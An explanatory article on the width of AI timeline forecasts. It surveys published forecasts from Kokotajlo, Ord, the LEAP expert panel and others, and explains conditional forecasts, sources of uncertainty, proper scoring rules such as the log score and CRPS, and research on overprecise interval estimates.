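# How wide should a forecast of AI timelines be?

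## What does the width of an AI timeline mean, and how wide are current forecasts?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or of effect on the world. Some forecasters mean AI that could do nearly any remote job, some mean AI that has doubled the pace of science, and many use the loose term artificial general intelligence (AGI). Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over dates, though newspapers tend to report a single year. Such a distribution might give one probability that AI reaches the level by 2028, higher ones by 2035 and 2060, and some chance that it does so in the far future or never.

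The width of a forecast can matter more than its centre to anyone who has to plan, though most of the public argument is about the centre. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance of arrival by 2035. One puts 80% of her probability between 2032 and 2039, while the other spreads the same 80% from 2028 to 2075. The first would tell a ministry that it probably has five years to prepare. The second would say that arrival within two years is a real possibility, but that a forty-year research programme might still finish in time.

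A forecaster can err by claiming to know more than the evidence supports or by hedging until the forecast is useless. We can use the terms below, most of them from research on forecasting in general, to tell which error someone has made.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantile | The date by which a forecaster gives a stated probability of arrival | Someone who gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2028 has a 10% quantile of 2028 |
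| 80% interval | The span from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile | With 10% by 2028 and 90% by 2075, the interval is 47 years wide |
| Coverage | The share of a forecaster's intervals that turn out to contain the true value | 13 of 20 intervals contain the answer, so coverage is 65% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | It rains on 30% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain |
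| Sharpness | How concentrated a forecast is, whether or not it is right | 2032–2039 is sharper than 2028–2075, even if AGI arrives in 2060 |
| Overprecision | Giving distributions or intervals narrower than one's actual errors justify | A forecaster's "80% intervals" contain the answer 45% of the time |

Coverage and calibration describe a record of many forecasts, but AGI will arrive at most once. If it arrives in 2060, the forecaster who gave 2032–2039 has missed, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals also miss one time in five. So a single timeline can't show whether its author is overprecise. That takes other evidence, such as the same person's shorter-range forecasts or the record of people making similar judgments.

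### Why timelines lean to the right

For a forecaster who thinks the milestone still lies ahead, arrival can't come before today but may come very late, so the distribution has a long right tail. An author at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that publishes its own model of AI progress, gives a further reason for this tail. Growth in computing power and human research labour slows the further out one projects, so the same amount of remaining progress takes more years, and uncertainty about that amount spreads over more years too. Evidence that pushes arrival later can therefore widen a forecaster's timeline, although the author expects uncertainty to shrink on average as data come in.

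In a lopsided distribution, the mode, median and mean usually differ. The mode is the single most likely year, the median is the date with a 50% chance of arrival by then, and the mean is the average date, weighted by probability. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, and has a reputation for expecting AGI soon. His mode was 2028 and his median was 2030, and he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028.

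The mean is more sensitive than the median to very late arrival times. If arrival is equally likely at 1, 2, 4, 10 and 50 years from now, the median is 4 years and the mean is 13.4. If the 50 becomes 200, the mean rises to 43.4 while the median stays at 4. If there is any chance that arrival never happens, the mean has no finite value. This is a good reason to describe timelines by their quantiles, and to be wary of an "average" date unless its author explains it.

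Mixing up mode and median has caused confusion. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the scenario's co-authors, explained that the team had kept 2027 as the central year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, although his median had already moved to 2028. Other members of the team had later medians. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) corrected several newspapers that had compared the old mode with newer medians and reported a large delay. Kokotajlo's median was by then December 2030, nearly four years after his 2027 mode but only about two and a half years after his earlier median, if "2028" means the middle of that year.

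### Published widths

Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", as Ord reports it, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. That is at least 23 years wide, although the press treats him as predicting a particular date. Ord splits the same forecast by American presidential term, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. On these figures, a plan that assumes the most likely term has a 65% chance of being wrong.

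Ord's own forecast is wider. He forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing aims that its makers did not intend). His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away (about 2029 to 2126). He gives roughly a one in five chance of arrival within five years. Both his forecast and Kokotajlo's stretch further toward late dates than early ones, even when measured as ratios to the median. Ord's 10% quantile is a quarter as far away as his median, and his 90% quantile is more than eight times as far. For Kokotajlo, the corresponding figures are about a quarter and more than six.

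The largest recent survey with a precise definition of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gives an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance before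 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happens by then.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives dates for two more groups. As of February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus, on average, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Thousands of published AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

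The newest timelines are a good deal shorter. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reported that all six authors, including Kokotajlo, now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027. That is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human team without any AI. For the milestone in Kokotajlo's March forecast, which the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), their probabilities of arrival before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much.

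| Forecaster | Milestone | Published quantiles | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | Matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% some time after 2050 | Forethought |
| Ord, March 2026 | Could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of progress | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2038, 90% by about 2126 | Forethought |
| Median LEAP expert, April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals | If before 2100: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute |
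| Metaculus users, February 2026 | Four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 | 80,000 Hours |
| Six AI Futures authors, November 2026 | Same as Kokotajlo's, without deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author | Lifland and colleagues |

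The LEAP figures in the table are quartiles, so the 26 years from 2039 to 2065 cover only the middle half of the probability, and an 80% interval from the same experts would be wider. For Metaculus users and the AI researchers, the table gives only the left half of each distribution, so it doesn't show how long a right tail they expect.

The November figures also rest heavily on a new estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that most of the speedup came from AI. Lifland and his co-authors call this estimate their single biggest source, and warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in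 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the short forecasts. He uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI to argue that systems manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing.

Even if the six authors are right that the median is near, the timeline can still be wide. An author who gives 50% before 2028 must fit that half of the distribution between now and then, a span of a year or two, but can spread the other 50% over all later years.

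Some forecasts are narrow. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in early 2025 expected systems comparable to a country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". But such confidence is rare among people who publish full distributions. Ord notes that every 80% interval in the research group Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates was at least 50 years wide.

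### Forecasts with an "if" attached

The LEAP dates are conditional. They describe what experts expect *if* AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives a 20% chance that it doesn't. To get an ordinary, unconditional timeline, multiply:

P(arrival by a given year) = P(arrival before 2100) × P(arrival by that year, if before 2100)

If the median answers were one person's forecast, the chance of AGI would be 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, 0.8 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050, and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065. An unconditional probability of 50% corresponds to a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% at 2050 and the 75% at 2065. A straight line between those two points puts the unconditional median at about 2057 instead of 2050.

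The condition changes the width of the forecast far more than its centre. By the same method, the unconditional 25% quantile falls near 2042 and the 75% quantile near 2091, though the later date is rough because it assumes probability is spread evenly from 2065 to 2100. The middle half of the unconditional distribution covers about 49 years, compared with 26 for the published range of 2039 to 2065. Treating the published range as this forecaster's unconditional view of AGI would therefore understate the width by almost half. The 90% quantile has no date this century, because only 80% of the probability falls before 2100.

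Other conditions are easier to miss. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming that there would be none. This makes Kokotajlo's March distribution and the group's November figures hard to compare exactly. Anyone who uses the new forecasts to predict what will actually happen also has to judge how likely politics is to slow development. Someone who gives 50% to TED-AI before 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 20% chance that a slowdown would push it past that date, should put the overall probability at 40%.

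### The median expert is not a person

The institute takes the median across LEAP's experts separately for each question, but the conversion above treated these medians as one person's forecast. The median 25% date, the median 75% date and the 80% probability of arrival before 2100 may each come from a different expert. The 2057 figure is a fair conversion of the published numbers, but it may not match any panelist's own forecast.

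This procedure can also hide a great deal of width. Imagine a panel of three, each of whom gives quartiles:

| Expert | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| B | 2045 | 2050 | 2055 |
| C | 2065 | 2070 | 2075 |

The median answers are 2045, 2050 and 2055, which happen to be B's, and they suggest that the panel knows the date to within about a decade. Averaging the three experts' probabilities for each date gives a combined forecast called a linear pool. If their distributions barely overlap, the pool's quartiles fall at 2033 and 2065, so its middle half covers 32 years instead of 10. Taking the median answer to each question gives roughly the width of a typical expert's forecast and leaves out most of the distance between A's and C's.

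### Three things that people call uncertainty

In discussions of AI timelines, "uncertainty" can mean the spread within one forecaster's distribution, disagreement between forecasters, or vagueness in how the milestone is defined. It helps to distinguish these because they call for different responses.

Individual experts are very uncertain in their AI forecasts, and they also disagree widely with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that these two sources each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts across all the panel's questions. Those questions cover many AI topics, so the figure isn't specific to AGI dates. It does suggest that one expert's interval, or the scatter of experts' medians, leaves out about half of the variation. Ord takes lasting expert disagreement as a reason for everyone to hold a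 wide distribution, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the panel's figures alone.

Forecasters can share a model and still disagree, though evidence can in principle resolve a disagreement about the world. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland publish together and use the same model with their own inputs. In January 2026 their AGI medians were December 2030 and January 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both about a year and a half earlier, so the gap stayed about the same. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that the two had not drawn closer even as Kokotajlo's median came within two and a half years of the present, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". After the METR report appeared, both came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

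The milestone itself is also vague. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud or above it, but as they climb, the haze thickens gradually and no single step takes them in. He thinks that AI is already in the haze, and mentions the argument in a February 2026 *Nature* article that current systems count as AGI. A reader who accepts that argument would put AGI's arrival in the past, while Ord sets a higher bar and thinks it hasn't arrived yet.

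Small changes of wording can move answers by decades. The AI researchers who gave 2047 as their median for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people gave the automation of all occupations only a 20% chance by 2079. 80,000 Hours finds this hard to explain, since occupations are bundles of tasks. It suspects that some respondents were thinking of jobs like the priesthood that people will want humans to keep, or didn't think carefully. It also criticizes the Metaculus definition because the robotics requirement may delay the date past the point that matters for remote work, and because a system could meet the definition without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

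To see what vagueness does to width, imagine a forecaster who knows exactly what AI will be able to do in every future year. She knows that a lenient judge will declare AGI in 2027 and a strict one in 2035, and she doesn't know which judge will rule. Her forecast still has to span eight years, and she has nothing left to learn about AI. In general, write T for the arrival date and D for the definition that the eventual judge applies. Then, as long as the variances are finite,

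Var(T) = E[Var(T | D)] + Var(E[T | D])

The term after the equals sign is the average variance under a fixed definition, which research on AI can shrink. The last term is the variance in expected dates between definitions. Suppose the standard deviation is 6 years under any fixed definition, and the standard deviation of expected dates between definitions is 4 years. The total standard deviation is then √(36 + 16), or about 7.2 years. If excellent evidence reduces the 6 to 1, the total falls only to √(1 + 16), or about 4.1 years. Differences between definitions made up under a third of the variance before that evidence, and make up nearly all of it afterward. This fits Ord's remark that such concepts become less useful as one gets close to them.

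A forecaster can remove this part of the width without further research by defining the event being forecast. LEAP specifies a percentile and a price, and a majority of its panel decides whether the definition has been met. But a precise test may not match the event that people care about. LEAP's forecasters have to predict a vote of their colleagues, who may take years to agree that an existing system qualifies. Ord keeps his threshold loose because he wants to forecast the moment that matters for planning. His examples are AI that could take over, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress, which could easily arrive years apart. AI Futures publishes separate forecasts for several defined milestones, which at least lets readers see how much of the spread in dates comes from the choice of milestone.

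## What width earns the best score?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Forecasters who care about their grades will choose the width that scores best, so a badly chosen rule can lead them to forecasts that are much too narrow or much too wide.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives before 2040, and her reward is the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she reports a probability p of arrival before 2040, her expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which equals 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest at p = 1, so she does best by claiming certainty. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability, her expected reward is 0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.6, the probability she believes. A scoring rule is *proper* if honest reporting gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper*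 if every other report gives a worse one.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, measured how much an improper scoring rule can distort the width of a forecast. They took 16,015 two-day forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each combining five runs of a weather model. They turned each forecast into a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on the average of the five runs, with a standard deviation of r times the spread of the runs. The typical error was 3.30 millibars and the typical spread was only 2.13, so a sensible r had to be well above 1. Under four strictly proper rules, the best r was between 1.62 and 2.41. Under the improper rule, which rewarded a forecast by its probability density at the observed pressure, the best r was 0.05, making the forecasts far too narrow.

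### The best width for a normal forecast

The simplest strictly proper rule to work with is the logarithmic score, or log score. A forecast of a date has a probability density f, which is the probability per year around each date. If the event happens at date y, then

loss = −ln f(y)

The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A forecast that beats another by one nat put about 2.7 times as much probability on what happened. The loss depends only on the density at the actual outcome, not on the probabilities of outcomes that didn't happen (*Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, 2016).

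Now suppose the forecast is normal, with centre m and standard deviation s, and write Y for the uncertain outcome. Putting the formula for the bell curve into the log score and averaging over outcomes gives

expected loss = ln s + E[(Y − m)²] / (2s²) + a constant

Widening the forecast raises the first term, because it spreads the probability more thinly. It also lowers the second term, because a given error looks smaller next to a larger s. To find the balance, take the derivative with respect to s, which is 1/s − E[(Y − m)²]/s³, and set it to zero. The best width is

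s² = E[(Y − m)²]

The best standard deviation squared is therefore the expected squared error. If the outcomes have mean μ and standard deviation σ, that error splits into two parts:

s² = σ² + (μ − m)²

The best variance for a forecast is the variance of outcomes, which would remain even if the forecaster had the centre exactly right, plus the square of the error in her centre. If outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 6 years and her centre is 8 years off, the best standard deviation is √(36 + 64), or 10 years.

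She can't know that her centre is 8 years too early, or she would move it. But she may have good reason to think that centres like hers are typically off by about 8 years in either direction. In that case she should replace the last term with the average squared error she expects in the centre, and the best width is still 10 years. A forecaster's width should include the error she expects in her own centre. If she reports only the 6 years that her model implies, she is assuming that the model has the centre exactly right.

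The derivation assumes that the forecast is normal, but the outcomes can have any distribution with a finite variance. Timelines usually have long right tails, so it often makes more sense to apply the formula to the logarithm of the waiting time. For example, if a forecaster's median is 10 years from now and her model implies a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale, her 80% interval runs from about 4 to 25 years away. If she also expects the centre to be off by about 0.7 on that scale, the total standard deviation is √(0.49 + 0.49), or 0.99, and the interval widens to about 3 to 36 years, with most of the extra years on the late side.

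### What a wrong width costs

Suppose the centre is right and the forecaster's standard deviation is k times the ideal one. Subtracting the best achievable expected loss from hers gives

extra loss = ln k + 1/(2k²) − 1/2

The table shows this penalty for several values of k, and the share of outcomes her "80% intervals" would contain if outcomes were normally distributed.

| Width as a multiple of the ideal (k) | Extra loss in nats | True coverage of an "80% interval" |
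| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 2.90 | 33% |
| 1/2 | 0.81 | 48% |
| 2/3 | 0.22 | 61% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 99% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 99.99% |

Intervals half the ideal width lower a forecaster's score about two and a half times as much as intervals twice the ideal width, and the gap grows quickly for larger mistakes. Small mistakes in either direction hardly matter. Intervals that are 50% too wide lower the score by only 0.13 nats per question.

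Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that the log score has this asymmetry for several other families of distributions, including the log-normal when width is measured on the log scale, as in the 10-year example above. They also found exceptions, such as the inverse gamma family, where the log score penalizes a forecast more for being too wide than for being too narrow. So "when in doubt, go wide" describes the log score well in common cases, but not in all of them.

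A forecaster should report her honest distribution without padding it for safety, because the scoring rule is proper and any departure from that distribution lowers her expected score. The asymmetry does affect how she should combine her guesses about the width. Suppose she thinks the right standard deviation is equally likely to be 5 years or 20. The best single normal forecast then has s² = (25 + 400)/2, so s is about 14.6 years, more than the simple average of 12.5. That figure already accounts for her doubt about the width, so padding it would count the same doubt twice.

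The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an outcome that then happens. The organisers of FluSight, a flu forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, dealt with this by capping the penalty at 10 nats. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) notes that the cap makes the score improper. Once a probability is small enough to reach the cap, rounding it down to zero adds no further penalty. Scoring AI timelines this way would likely cause the same problem with forecasters who confidently leave no probability after some final date.

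### Scoring an interval

Many forecasters publish only an interval, and the log score needs a full distribution. The *interval score* fills this gap. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

loss = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

The second term is zero if the interval contains the outcome. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and 2/α is 10, so each year between the outcome and the interval worsens the score as much as ten years of width.

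The factor of ten makes the rule proper. Moving the late end of the interval one year later always adds one year of width, but it removes about ten years of penalty if arrival comes after that end. The move improves the expected score until the chance of such a late arrival falls to 10%, so the best late end is the 90% quantile. By the same reasoning, the best early end is the 10% quantile.

We can apply this to the two forecasters from the start of the previous section, whose 80% intervals were 2032–2039 and 2028–2075.

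| Year of arrival | Loss for 2032–2039 | Loss for 2028–2075 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 7 + 10 × 5 = 57 | 47 + 10 × 1 = 57 |
| 2036 | 7 | 47 |
| 2043 | 7 + 10 × 4 = 47 | 47 |
| 2060 | 7 + 10 × 21 = 217 | 47 |

The narrow interval scores better if arrival falls between 2028 and 2043, even in the years it misses by a little. For each year that arrival falls after 2043, the narrow interval's loss grows by ten years more than the wider one's, until the wider interval starts to miss too. Whether the narrow interval was a good bet depends on how much probability really lay beyond 2043.

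### A score that prefers the narrow mistake

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is the main alternative to the log score. For a timeline, it is based on the gap between the forecast's cumulative probability of arrival by each date and the outcome, which is 0 before arrival and 1 afterward. Squaring these gaps and adding them up over all dates gives a loss in years. If someone names a single date with certainty, the loss is the number of years by which they were wrong.

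Like the log score, CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, but it penalises a forecast more for being too wide than for being too narrow by the same factor, while the log score does the opposite. For a normal forecast with the right centre and an ideal standard deviation of 10 years, the best expected loss is about 5.6 years. Halving the standard deviation adds 0.46 years to that loss, and doubling it adds 0.92. Buchweitz and colleagues proved that CRPS favours the narrower forecast in expectation whenever two forecasts differ from the true distribution only in scale, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor.

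Neither asymmetry changes what an honest forecaster should report, but both affect who wins when everyone is somewhat wrong. In the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of American deaths from many teams, one team came sixth under the log score and second under CRPS, while another fell from fourth to eighth. Teams with relatively narrow forecasts generally ranked at least as high under CRPS as under the log score. In the sea-level pressure data, the best multiplier for the spread of the model runs was likewise smaller under CRPS, at 1.62, than under the log score, at 2.41. Gneiting and Raftery trace the larger number to cases in which the five runs agreed almost perfectly but were wrong. The log score penalizes such cases so heavily that they raise the best multiplier for all the other forecasts too.

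The argument for CRPS is that near misses deserve some credit. Bracher and colleagues imagine two forecasts of how many hospital beds a city will need, where the true number turns out to be 190. One forecast has a mean of 60, and the other has a mean of 80 and a smaller spread. The first gets a slightly better log score because its wider spread made 190 a little less implausible. But a planner would have done better with the second, because its pessimistic scenario called for 128 beds instead of 118. The second also gets the better score under a close approximation to CRPS.

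CRPS has two drawbacks for AI timelines, though. If a forecast includes some chance that AGI never arrives, its cumulative probability never reaches 1, so if AGI does arrive, the loss is infinite unless the scorer stops counting at a date such as 2100. The ranking of forecasts can also depend on whether the scorer measures time in years or log-years. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that a smooth change of scale leaves comparisons under the log score unchanged but can reverse them under other strictly proper scores. Since a wait that could last 2 years or 100 has no natural scale, this seems a good reason to prefer the log score here, at least for comparing full distributions.

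### Why coverage isn't enough

A simpler test would be to check that about 80% of a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the answer. This is worth doing, but it is easy to pass with useless forecasts. Someone could get 80% coverage by answering eight questions out of ten with "between now and the end of time" and the other two with a single implausible day. If the goal were to contain the answer as often as possible, he could give the endless range every time.

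Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed a better goal of making forecasts as sharp as possible *subject to* calibration. By this standard, the best of several well-calibrated forecasters is the one with the narrowest distributions. They illustrated this with a simulation of 10,000 days. Each day had an underlying state, such as today's weather, that a forecaster could observe, and the outcome was that state plus random noise.

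| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal: uses the state correctly | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Biased at random: shifts the forecast up or down, or makes it too wide | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused: adds a second, spurious possibility | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Climatological: ignores the state and gives the long-run distribution every day | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |

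These four forecasters have nearly the same coverage, but the ideal forecaster gets a clearly better log score than the climatological one. The climatological forecaster is well calibrated but ignores current information. In AI forecasting, her counterpart would be someone who gave the same very wide timeline in 2015 and in 2026, whatever had happened in between.

The same thing happened with real data. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of predicting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts from each. The method with the best CRPS had 90% intervals that contained the actual wind speed 88.4% of the time, which was further from 90% than either of the other methods. It scored best because its intervals were the narrowest, averaging 5.31 metres per second wide, compared with 6.55 and 7.51 for the others.

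A poor forecast can still pass a test of both coverage and average width. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a process that was much harder to predict at some times than at others, and compared several kinds of 95% interval. The kind with the smallest average width covered 94.98% of outcomes, but it shrank to a single point when the process was most uncertain, because covering the outcome then would have required the most width. The ordinary interval between the correct quantiles was about 5% wider on average but had a better interval score, with a loss of 9.55 against 10.64. A proper score penalizes the shrinking because it compares each forecast with its own outcome.

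Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to making ideal forecasts, but didn't prove it. They also constructed forecasters who pass one common test of calibration and are sharper than the ideal forecaster. So the principle works only with demanding kinds of calibration, such as calibration within many different subsets of questions.

### Estimating the width from a short record

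The formula for the best width uses the expected squared error, and the obvious way to estimate that is to average one's past squared errors. The resulting width is the one that would have scored best on those past questions. This method is a case of maximum likelihood, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains is equivalent to choosing the distribution that minimises the log score.

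A forecaster who estimates her typical error from a short record will tend to make her intervals too narrow. Suppose she has made five comparable forecasts and was off by −3, 1, 4, −2 and 5 years. The squares add up to 55, so the average squared error is 11 and its square root is about 3.3 years. If that were the true standard deviation, an 80% interval would extend 1.28 times as far, or about 4.3 years, on each side of the centre. But five errors could easily have been small by luck. To allow for this, she can replace the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails that statisticians use when they estimate a spread from few observations. With five errors, the multiplier rises from 1.28 to 1.48, and the interval extends 4.9 years on each side. If she kept using 1.28, her 80% intervals would contain the truth only about 74% of the time.

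| Number of past errors | Multiplier for an 80% interval | Multiplier for a 98% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.89 | 6.96 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 2.76 |
| 30 | 1.31 | 2.46 |
| Unlimited | 1.28 | 2.33 |

A short record therefore affects the extremes of a forecast much more than the middle. With five past errors, 80% intervals should be 15% wider and 98% intervals about 45% wider.

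These multipliers assume that the forecaster's errors average zero in the long run. If she doesn't know whether she tends to be early or late, she should correct her centre for her average past error and multiply the sample standard deviation by about 1.68. The calculation also assumes that the errors are normal, independent and of the same typical size as the next one. If five forecasts all failed because of one surprise, they are closer to one observation than to five, and no multiplier can correct for that.

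### Scoring an event that happens once

Proper scores favour the ideal forecast on average, but AGI will supply at most one outcome, which reveals little about whether a forecast was too narrow. If the ideal forecast is a normal distribution, a forecast with the same centre and half the width gets a better log score whenever the outcome lands within 0.68 of the ideal forecast's standard deviations from the centre. That happens 50% of the time, even though the narrow forecast scores 0.81 nats worse on average. Over ten independent questions, a forecaster who was always this overprecise would still beat an ideal one about 8% of the time, and it takes 14 questions to bring that chance below 5%.

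Late dates make this worse because nobody can score them for decades. Ord's 90% quantile is about 2126, and nobody making forecasts today is likely to see whether it was right. Scoring can start before AGI arrives, since each year without it is evidence. Suppose one forecaster gave a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and another gave 10%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, their losses so far are −ln 0.5 = 0.69 and −ln 0.9 = 0.11. But these scores depend only on how much probability each forecaster put on arrival by the end of 2030. Two people who both gave 10% would have identical scores at that point, even if one had put all the rest before 2045 and the other had spread it over the next century.

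Under the log score, a series of yearly forecasts ("Will AGI arrive in 2028?"), each assuming that AGI hasn't arrived yet, is equivalent to a single timeline forecast. The yearly losses add up to the loss on the whole timeline, so asking yearly questions doesn't lengthen a forecaster's record. Each year without AGI also provides little evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of arrival each year and another gives 10%. After ten years without AGI, the first is ahead by only 0.54 nats, which means that ten "no" outcomes favour her forecasts over her rival's by a factor of just 1.7.

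Nearer milestones, such as a given score on a benchmark or a given level of AI revenue, provide new outcomes that can show whether someone's one-year ranges are too narrow. Applying that result to a range of several decades requires an assumption about how errors grow with time, which the milestones can't test. Bracher and colleagues recommend looking at scores separately for each forecasting horizon, partly because scores on long-range questions vary more and can dominate the average. Milestones in AI also tend to share causes. If overall progress is faster than expected, a forecaster may miss ten of them in the same direction, and those misses would be much weaker evidence about her usual width than ten unrelated ones.

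All these rules grade a single distribution, so a forecaster who gives a range of probabilities for each date needs a different scoring method. For an ordinary timeline, the main evidence about whether the width is right has to come from elsewhere, starting with how often people's ranges have contained the answer on resolved questions.

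## How often do people's ranges contain the answer?

People's ranges usually contain the answer much less often than they should. In McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv's *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008), ranges meant to contain the answer 90% of the time typically contain it about 50% of the time. The shortfall depends on who is estimating, what they are estimating and, to a surprising degree, how the question is worded.

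Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran the best-known early experiments at Harvard in the late 1960s. They had students estimate quantities such as American egg production in 1965. Block and Harper explain in *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) that each student named quantiles directly. Only about a third of the true values fell between the students' lower and upper quartiles, when half should have. The students also gave outer limits that about 2% of the true values should have fallen outside, but roughly 40% did.

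Soll and Klayman (2004) used similar questions, including the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. When they asked people for a single 80% range, it contained the answer 39% of the time. Random variation in the width of people's ranges explains some of this shortfall. If half of someone's 80% ranges are half the ideal width and the other half are 1.5 times the ideal, the average width is right. But with normal errors, the ranges contain the answer only about 71% of the time, because the narrow ones lose more hits than the wide ones gain. Soll and Klayman found that the main cause was that people's ranges were too narrow on average, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

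### Experts and real forecasts

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013), which Moore describes in *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results*, tested people on a subject they know rather than on trivia. Over a decade, chief financial officers made more than 13,300 forecasts of the S&P 500 share index's return over the next year. Their 80% intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return. A decade holds only about ten separate one-year returns, and one of these included the crash of 2008.

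The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters has a longer record. The economists surveyed assign probabilities to ranges of future growth and inflation. Campbell and Moore studied 16,559 of these forecasts made since 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time.

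In the same survey, overprecision seems to grow with the forecasting horizon. Researchers writing for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that the economists' stated uncertainty roughly matched their actual errors for short forecasts but not for horizons beyond a year. Slashdot's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* summarizes the same research but reports that errors were two to four times the stated uncertainty for forecasts two to four quarters ahead. It also reports that the economists expected larger errors than they made for forecasts of less than three months. Someone whose one-year AI forecasts have held up well therefore can't assume that their twenty-year range is equally good.

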